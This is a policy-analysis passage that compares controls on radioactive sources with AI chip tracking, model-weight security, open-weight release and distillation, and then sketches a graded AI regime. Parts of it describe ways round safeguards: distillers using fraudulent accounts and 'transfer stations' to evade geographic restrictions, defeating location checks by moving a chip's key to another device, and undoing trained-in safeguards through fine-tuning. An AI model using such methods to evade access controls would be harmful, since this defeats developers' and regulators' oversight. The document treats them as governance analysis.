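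The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The median estimate is 140,000, more than the number of sources in the NRC's system. The range is wide because investigators see only the smuggling attempts that fail, so Grunewald and Fist had to infer the rest from reports of sales and seizures.

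Criminal cases show that single schemes can be large. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news outlet. The charges are allegations, and because the figure covers whole servers, it cannot be converted directly into a number of chips.

The usual method is to sell chips legally to a company in a third country, which then passes them on. IAEA guidance on radioactive sources addresses a similar risk by having the exporting government check the buyer's history and the importing country's ability to supervise the sources. Malaysia, a growing site for data centers, has begun to supervise such transfers of chips. Since July 2025, anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips from the country has needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least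 30 days ahead.

### Location by signal delay

A seller could also ask the chip itself. The method works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

The random number prevents anyone from recording an answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

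distance ≤ c × round trip / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. For a reply that arrives after ten milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km

The chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. It is probably closer, because light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and network equipment adds delay. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

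The check's usefulness depends on geography. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. A reply within ten milliseconds would rule out the whole Chinese mainland. The Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 kilometers from Taipei, so a server there would need a reply within 1.7 milliseconds to exclude it. Ordinary network delays could easily push a chip that really is in Taiwan over that limit. The scheme's operator would need servers close to the chips, probably several.

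A thief could also defeat the check by extracting a chip's secret key and putting it in a device that stays behind and answers for the chip. A chip that is unplugged or offline does not reply, and the seller cannot tell whether it is broken, in storage or smuggled. The rule would have to treat long silence as a possible loss, as the NRC does when a receipt report does not arrive. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from reply delays, which suggests that the basic method is practical.

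### The Chip Security Act and export rules

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require a way to check where exported AI chips are. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's word.

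Three companies have written to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to Sputnik. All three develop location technology and would benefit from the requirement, so their support is little better as evidence than the industry association's opposition.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose inspections or company statements instead of signal checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which would require the department to impose a mechanism within one year of enactment, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the inspections are only "periodic", which would let a holder prepare for them. The objection is sound regardless. An announced count, such as the January comparison for radioactive sources, can catch honest mistakes,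 but someone who sells chips illegally could borrow replacements for the day. Company statements would be an even weaker check, for the same reason that forged licenses fooled sellers of Category 3 sources.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law, and its best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their own versions of the defense bill by mid-October. In mid-November the act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate text, and Rehman expected the final wording in December.

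The export rules keep changing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming refusal of licenses to sell China chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200 and began considering them case by case. In June it closed a possible loophole that had let advanced chips reach countries under a US arms embargo through third countries, Sputnik reported. A new location requirement would therefore enforce limits that the government has both loosened and tightened within a year.

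In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which left the United States with no export control written specifically for weights.

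### Where chips differ from sources

A Category 1 source is dangerous by itself, but a single AI chip is not. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best. At a third of that speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, one chip would need about 9,500 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all 140,000 chips in the median smuggling estimate were H100s and worked together, they would need:

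10²⁶ / (140,000 × 10¹⁵ / 3) ≈ 2.1 million seconds ≈ 25 days

The real chips were of mixed types and went to many buyers, so nobody could have used them this way. But the calculation shows that almost all of the hazard comes from combining chips. No chip has a D value, and a register would have to add up all the chips one operator controls, wherever they are, because computers in different buildings can share a task over a network. Source regulators add up only the sources someone can reach through a single barrier.

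A chip's location also matters less than a radioactive source's. Someone has to be near a cobalt capsule to use or steal it, but a customer in one country can rent chips in another. Every chip in a Malaysian data center could pass its location check while the entire center served a company that the export rules are meant to exclude. Regulators would need to know who the customers are, which calls for rules on data centers more than on chips.

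A chip's location does not reveal what the chip is computing. The same hardware can train a model for drug research or run a copy of stolen weights, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Tracking chips can slow the construction of large computing clusters in places where a government does not want them, but it is a poor way to find a dangerous model that already exists.

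### The Manchester Compact as a voluntary start

AI has no equivalent of the Code of Conduct, but the United Kingdom has proposed an international agreement that could become one. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

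Although the Code of Conduct is voluntary, 153 states have endorsed it. Reaching that number took more than twenty years. Governments strengthened the text after the 2001 attacks and added the export guidance in 2004, when some of them asked for more detail. Beginning as a page of principles would not by itself be a reason to dismiss the compact.

The code had advantages that the compact so far lacks. It applies to sources above a stated ratio of activity to D value, so a government that signs up knows which objects it has promised to control. It asks for specific measures, such as a register, a regulator with the power to revoke licenses, and notice before an export. The IAEA already had staff to run meetings, publish the list of supporters and help countries that had no regulator. States also had little competitive reason to neglect controls, because none expected to gain an advantage over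 its rivals by keeping poor track of its radioactive sources. AI developers and their governments, however, may well expect to gain from disclosing less than others do.

The G20 is a reasonable place to begin, since it includes the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are. Its members could copy the easier parts of the radioactive source regime without first agreeing on categories of AI hazard. Each government could name a contact person for AI incidents, use a common form for reporting them, and promise to warn other countries promptly when someone steals the weights of a leading model. They could also publish which states had made the promise. Notice and consent for exports of weights would be harder to arrange, because an exporting government would first have to know about the transfer.

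## What copying does to a graded regime

The rules for radioactive sources rely on unstated physical facts. A capsule is in one place at a time, its activity falls every day, it gives off radiation that instruments can detect, and nobody can copy it by studying it. Model weights have none of these properties. Copying therefore weakens most of the tools used to control radioactive sources, though some much more than others. The tools that work best for weights are applied before the weights leave the developer.

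### Theft with nothing missing

When a thief takes a radioactive capsule, inspectors will find it missing at the next check, so the interval between checks limits how long the theft can stay hidden. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so no check of the storage will reveal the theft.

The company has to notice the copying as it happens, from records of who opened the files and how much data left the network. If monitoring catches nine thefts in ten, a hospital would still discover the tenth at its weekly check, but an AI company may not learn of it until someone uses the copy openly.

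False alarms are also harder to settle. A guard who hears an alarm at night can rule out theft by checking that the source is still in the storeroom. Finding the weights in place doesn't help an engineer who sees an unexplained transfer of data, because a thief could have copied them. The company has to trace the transfer or assume the weights were stolen.

Copying also weakens reporting deadlines, because they run from the moment of discovery. A four-hour deadline achieves little if the company discovers the theft a year late. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a Mistral model in 2024 became known because someone posted the files online. A thief who wanted the weights for private use would have had no reason to post them, so the public record mostly contains leaks by people who did not mind discovery.

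### Copies that nobody can recall

Finding a lost source ends the danger from it. Finding a stolen copy of a model does so only if no other copy exists. Suppose investigators have a 90 percent chance of recovering any one item. They will recover a single capsule nine times in ten. If a model has spread to 100 computers, and each recovery is independent, the chance of getting every copy back is:

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 38,000

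Even if regulators had an independent 99 percent chance of removing each of 100 copies of a model's weights, they would remove all of them only about 37 percent of the time. They would also have to know that 100 copies existed, and there is no register of copies. After the LLaMA leak, Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files on a network with no central operator.

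*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor users, cut them off, improve its safeguards as people find weaknesses, or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can undo the safeguards trained into the model. In radioactive source regulation, revoking a license is the last resort, and it works because officials can then collect the source. Revoking permission to hold a published model would make possession illegal but would not remove any copies.

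Copying also changes how a regulator would add up a holder's stock. A second copy of a model on the same server adds no new capabilities, though with enough chips two copies work twice as fast as one, so the regulator would have to add up computing power instead of files.

### The chance of a leak among many holders

A leading model may sit with its developer, several cloud companies, and government or business customers who run it on their own machines. If each of n holders has a chance p of leaking the weights in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in t years is:

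P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

With 20 holders and a 2 percent chance at each:

One year: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

Five years: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

The 2 percent is an assumption chosen for illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate.

| Holders | Yearly chance of a leak at each | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
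| 20 | 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting the number of holders to a quarter reduces the risk about as much as making each holder four times as secure, and often costs less. With 20 holders, keeping the five-year chance at 10 percent would require each to have a yearly rate of about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the assumed rate.

If 20 hospitals each held one cobalt source, the same formula would give an 87 percent chance of losing at least one source in five years. On average they would lose two, and the other 18 would still be under guard. But one leaked copy of a model can make it available to everyone, whatever precautions the other 19 holders take. The security of weights therefore depends heavily on the worst holder, whereas a source regulator can judge a program by the average one.

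The formula can overstate or understate the yearly chance of a leak. If all 20 holders use the same software, one flaw could expose several at once, and when leaks cluster, a year with at least one is less likely. Unequal security has the opposite effect. With 19 holders at 1 percent and one at 21 percent, the average is still 2 percent but the yearly chance rises to 35 percent. A leak also doesn't necessarily make the weights public, since a government that stole them might guard them as carefully as the developer had.

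### Models that grow more dangerous with age

Decay helps the source regulator because a source's category is never higher than on the day it was made, unless an official overrides the ratio or someone stores sources together. A model's file stays the same while people find better ways to use it, so its category may be lowest on the day of its release.

In July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. In October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), while one version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 percent.

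Only 99 days passed between the two launches. Anyone who downloaded K3 in July already had the starting material for a model much better at hacking. Moonshot used far more computing power for the extra training than for training K3, so an amateur could not have repeated it. A state or a large company could have, and would have had no obligation to tell anyone. If an evaluator had tested K3 in July and given it a permanent category, that category would have been wrong by October.

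Some hazards shrink over time. A model's knowledge of a particular software flaw loses value as companies repair the flaw, so an old model might become less useful for attacking well-maintained networks. Many defenders are slow to make these repairs, however. Human bodies, by contrast, barely change, so a model's help with a pathogen would remain about as dangerous as it was.

### Nothing for a detector to find

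Radiation monitors at ports can screen container after container without any reason to suspect a particular one, which is how American officials found cesium in shipments of Indonesian shrimp. Weights give off nothing. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes if the computer stores each in four bits, as developers often do to save memory:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

A copied model fits on a portable drive, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data. It can also be sent abroad over the internet without passing through customs. To find it, investigators need a suspect and then legal access to the suspect's computers. Running the model is easier to notice than storing it, because a large model needs many chips and a good deal of electricity, but electricity use shows only that the computers are busy.

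### Ability without the file

A thief can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples and trained a small LLaMA model on them, for less than $600 in total. Source regulation has never had to deal with anything similar, since food that passes through a cobalt irradiator does not become a source.

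In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. That September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory, naming six Chinese companies and tracing the activity back to at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over many providers, used middlemen called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked.

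Anthropic published newer figures the same month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them by company. The figures cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
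| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On its busiest day, the Alibaba campaign reached nearly three million exchanges from just over 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic figures reported by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds over 24 hours.

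These numbers come from a company accusing its competitors, and China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". They also count questions and answers, and don't measure what the other models learned. The US agencies state that distillation significantly shortened development times and lowered costs, but outsiders cannot tell how much weaker a model such as Kimi K3 would be without it.

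Distillation seems to pass on ability unevenly. In July, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's model K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never took full control of a program, the most serious kind of attack, in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible because a student model learns only from the answers its teacher gives, and closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks. If so, refusals protect against copying as well as misuse. The protection did not last long here, since K3.1 Pro did far better on Moonshot's own hacking test three months later.

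A student model does not necessarily acquire its teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic argued in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep them. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks when the two institutes asked it to.

Distillation is difficult for a graded regime to control because it uses ordinary access to the model. Background checks, locked server rooms and limits on data transfer protect the model file, but a distiller opens an account and asks questions. Even Anthropic's most closely guarded models were exposed to this: *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was illicit distillation.

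Developers can make distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early results from new safeguards that left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to collect. EconoTimes adds that the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. If the useful data are proportional to the number of exchanges, a 90 percent cut would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to the equivalent of about 15 million, close to the three-company total that Anthropic called industrial-scale in February, but a 99 percent cut would leave only about 1.5 million.

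### How far open-weight models trail

As far as anyone knows, more uncontrolled copies now come from published weights than from theft. How long a dangerous ability stays under a company's control therefore depends mainly on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this on a general index of model ability. For each open-weight model, he looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The table sets his figures beside two other measures.

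| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days at release |
| General index (Raschka) | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days at release |
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 |
| General index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Cyberattack tests (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
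| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |

The last figure is from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by the maker of the Firefox browser, which favors open models. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, a model can complete half the time. In its fit, the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

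2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The length of tasks open models could complete was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few models can shift a trend like this considerably.

AISI found that the gap in cyberattack ability had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025. The releases Raschka compares show no such steady narrowing. The two findings do not conflict, because they concern different abilities, and a regulator would care more about cyberattack ability. All these lags probably understate how early developers know what is coming. Raschka compares public models, and companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased ones.

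Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in April 2026. By July the open model K3 had completed it too, in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. The ability thus reached open models in about three months, in a much less reliable form. That unreliability protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts with a one in ten chance each give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, defenders might notice the failed attempts. The Last Ones has no defenders and contains a deliberate way in.

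### Removing an ability before release

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less hazardous before publishing it. During training, the company had seen the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training by trial and reward. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

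It then compared a version of the model trained with the security material to the released version, a comparison that developers seldom publish. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to gain control of the program. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

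The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the 57-percentage-point improvement since K3. Skill at attacking software appears to be closely tied to skill at writing it, so a developer who wanted to remove much more of the attacking skill would probably have to accept a model that writes worse code. Dangerous knowledge might be easier to remove from a biology model, if it lies in fewer documents.

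Moonshot did not want open weights to raise the limit of what any model could do in hacking, and it justified the release by stating that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes Moonshot's argument seriously but notes that it relies on an internal test. Moonshot reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on that test. Anyone who wanted an open model for attacks could therefore use DeepSeek's, so Moonshot's restraint reduced the public hazard by less than its own numbers suggest.

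Like the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice, this reasoning assesses a model against what others have already released. The IAEA does not categorize radioactive sources this way. If every developer measures itself against the leader, the hazard level of the whole field can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

### The critics' case

Critics have argued for years that nuclear comparisons fail because AI can be copied. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the British research institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) note that a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Few people can get these materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is software used across all of society, and Afina and Lewis consider it difficult, if not impossible, to contain, especially as more of it becomes open source. They conclude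 that inspections like the IAEA's would not work.

They also objected to the sense of alarm. In 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential or catastrophic risk, and thought that talk of such risks drew attention away from harms already affecting minorities and poorer countries. They preferred regulation modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with products released in stages after audits and risk assessments. For international work, they suggested an advisory body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments.

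AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) further argues that AI is useful for almost everything, while the most significant use of nuclear technology is as a weapon. AI also lacks an input that governments can withhold. Advanced chips come closest because one Taiwanese company makes most of them, but smugglers already move them in large numbers, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. The nuclear regime is in effect a cartel that controls materials nobody else can get, and a cartel cannot work when outsiders have substitutes. If free models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, few people need the controlled ones.

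The last difference the essay describes is that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves. The essay favors building on bodies such as the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and warns that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work.

Both pieces are about nuclear weapons, and their points about general use and gradual value are weaker for radioactive sources, which are in everyday use and vary in hazard by degree. Their objections about traces and about AI having no input to withhold still apply. A regulator can control who gets cobalt-60 because making it in quantity takes a nuclear reactor, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them to a disk.

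Copying also weakens the regulatory models that the critics prefer. Once AI weights are on private computers, no agency can recall them the way the FDA can press a company to pull a drug from pharmacies. Of the FDA's controls, only its checks before sale would work unchanged for AI. The claim about evidence is also dated. AI models have since broken into simulated company networks without human help, though the networks had no active defenders. That does not establish an existential risk, but it makes the cybersecurity hazard much less hypothetical than it was in 2023.

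Those who favor drawing lessons from nuclear controls concede part of this. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue for controlling chips but accept that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. She also cites Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements and thinks AI verification could become about as manageable if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early.

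### What control can still do

A copy of a large model is useless without chips to run it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, which occupy 1.4 terabytes. Just storing them in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. This need for chips limits how many copies a criminal group can run at once, and it makes tracking chips useful even though tracking files is weak.

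People who lack the chips to run an open model can rent them, or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At these prices, the shortage of chips hinders training and mass use but hardly hinders a single attacker. Companies that rent out chips or run open models could still refuse suspicious customers if they were required to screen for them.

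The most capable models are still closed. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, ahead of K3.1 Pro with 337 and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, with 323. Controls on access and use therefore reach the most hazardous models, but only for a limited time. If the lag holds at three to seven months, an ability that appears in a closed model in January will probably be available in a freely downloadable model by August.

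This delay gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. It is also a reason to protect weights that an open model will soon match, since someone who stole and published Fable 5.2 would cut the lag from about three months to nothing. The strictest protection for a given set of weights may be needed for less than a year, whereas a cesium source needs guarding for centuries.

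How much the delay helps depends on the hazard. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks. A hospital replacing old equipment may need years, and three months would hardly be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. A category based only on how dangerous an ability is would not reflect this difference.

Control before release avoids the problems of theft, recall and detection, because the developer still has the only copies. It can test the model, remove abilities, or decide to keep the weights private. Moonshot removed abilities voluntarily, and a regulator could require the same comparison with and without the removed material, as Maier suggests asking of other developers. But a rule about release has to reach every developer whose models matter. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. A purely American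 ban would have had little effect on what people can download, because the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American one. Unless it was graded, the ban would also have stopped American developers from publishing models that nobody considers dangerous.

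## A graded AI regime worked through

The illustrative regime below combines pieces of published AI proposals with the parts of radioactive source regulation that still work for files, mostly those that take effect before a copy leaves its owner. No government has adopted it, and its numbers are round figures for testing how the parts fit together.

### Four hazard categories

The categories run from AI-1 (most dangerous) to AI-4. The IAEA uses five for radioactive sources, but capability tests are much cruder than measurements of activity, and a fifth category would imply more precision than they have. Government examiners test each model with its safeguards off. They compare the results with what the same people could do using the AI models of 2023, so the baseline stays fixed. The most dangerous result in any field determines the model's category, much as a radioactive substance takes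 the lower of its two D values.

| Category | Entry test | Security of weights | Permission | Tracking | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | Replaces the rare experts needed to design a new pandemic weapon, or breaks into many hardened critical systems | SL4, at three sites at most | License before any use, including the developer's own | Consent before each new copy | Prohibited |
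| AI-2 | Gives novices significant help with a known weapon of mass casualties, or usually breaks into a hardened network | SL3 | License before outside use | Report of each transfer by the next business day | Refused, unless an equally able model is already free |
| AI-3 | Speeds up trained specialists in either field, or sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network | SL2 | Notice 30 days before outside use | Developer's list of sites, confirmed yearly | Allowed after a review and a 90-day wait |
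| AI-4 | None of these | No special rule | None | None | Free |

The security levels come from RAND. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic recommends roughly security level 4 (SL4) across the industry once a model can replace the experts who develop novel weapons. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level if its competitors don't.

The exception in the AI-2 row changes the duty but not the category. If a foreign company has already published an equally capable model, blocking a domestic one achieves little, so the regulator can allow its release. The register still lists both models as AI-2, so anyone can see that the hazard of freely available models has risen.

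### The developer

A company comes under the regime if it spent more than $100 million on training AI models in the past year, if it trained a model on restricted biological data, or if one of its models reached AI-3 or above in anyone's tests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same spending threshold but also requires the company to have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Requiring both limits the law to a handful of rich companies but leaves out any cheap model that turns out to be dangerous, so the regime illustrated here also covers companies based on their training data or test results.

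A covered developer publishes a safety framework, names an officer responsible for it and reports incidents. Every quarter it confidentially tells the regulator how much of its own research is done by AI. ARI would also require a report within four business days of any material change. These reports take the place of a hazard category for AI research, because the pace of research is a property of a laboratory rather than of any one model.

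Examiners ask whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let accredited private firms take over much of the compliance checking once enough of them exist, but would never delegate the judgment of adequacy. Judging adequacy addresses the weakness of audits that only hold a company to its own vague promises. Examiners also assign the category. Under Anthropic's earlier policy the company did so itself, which, as GovAI notes, gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since a higher level could bring very costly safeguards or a pause.

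Under ARI's blueprint, federal standards can rise but never fall. This rule would prevent the sort of loosening that the NRC has proposed for Part 37, but it fits some hazards badly. A model's hacking skill can become less useful over time, for example, and a duty that cannot be relaxed would remain after the reason for it had gone.

The illustration uses ARI's emergency order, which can halt development or pull a model from service. The order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court can extend the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

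### The computing site

Any site that can perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, about a thousand H100 chips at their best, has to verify its customers' identities. At a third of peak speed, a site just below that line would need almost a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations:

10²⁵ / (10¹⁸ / 3) = 3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 347 days

ControlAI's proposed line is a tenth as high and would cover many more sites. To catch customers who split a run among several providers, each site reports anyone who uses more than 10²³ operations in a year, and one agency adds up the reports. A customer would have to spread a run of 10²⁵ operations over more than 100 sites to avoid being reported. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, 10²³ operations cost about $200,000, so the agency would receive the names of many ordinary businesses. For that reason, each report contains only the customer's name and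 total operations.

### The release of weights

Publishing weights gets the heaviest review because nobody can reverse it. Suppose examiners mistake one AI-2 model in ten for AI-3, and over several years ten such models come up for release. The chance that at least one gets out is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

A regulator can correct a mistake about a closed model by withdrawing the license, but it cannot recall model weights once they are released. The burden of proof should therefore be higher for releasing weights than for a commercial launch.

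The review also has to test the model after outsiders have trained it further, because tests of the model as delivered can miss capabilities that further training adds. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model did poorly on human viruses. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on sequences from human-infecting viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity.

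The US does the opposite. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The review is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, and ARI writes that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) describe the exempt group as lower-cost open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

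The exemption may be meant to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it means the government most closely reviews the releases it could undo.

A developer also cannot check where it stands under the framework. In September the White House had still not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October it was still unclear which models were covered. By contrast, a hospital can look up the D value of cobalt-60 and quickly work out its duties. Even if the AI tests are partly secret because they describe dangerous tasks, the regulator can publish the categories and the duties attached to each.

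### The user

The public gets an AI-2 model with its safeguards on. Someone who needs a dangerous ability applies for that ability alone, so a security firm cleared for network attacks gets no extra help with pathogens. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the parts such a system needs: risk levels for the tools, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan for tiered access, access depended on how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its purpose was.

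The federal government already takes part in these choices. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the regime illustrated here, officials would write the criteria and hear appeals, and the developers would decide individual approvals.

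Unverified accounts are also limited to 100 exchanges a day to hinder distillation. The Alibaba campaign would have needed about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to stay within that limit on its busiest day.

### A small biology model

A university laboratory trains a model with one billion weights on 500 billion tokens of genetic data. Training takes 3 × 10²¹ operations by the usual formula and costs about $6,000 in rented chips. The model predicts which mutations would help a respiratory virus escape antibodies.

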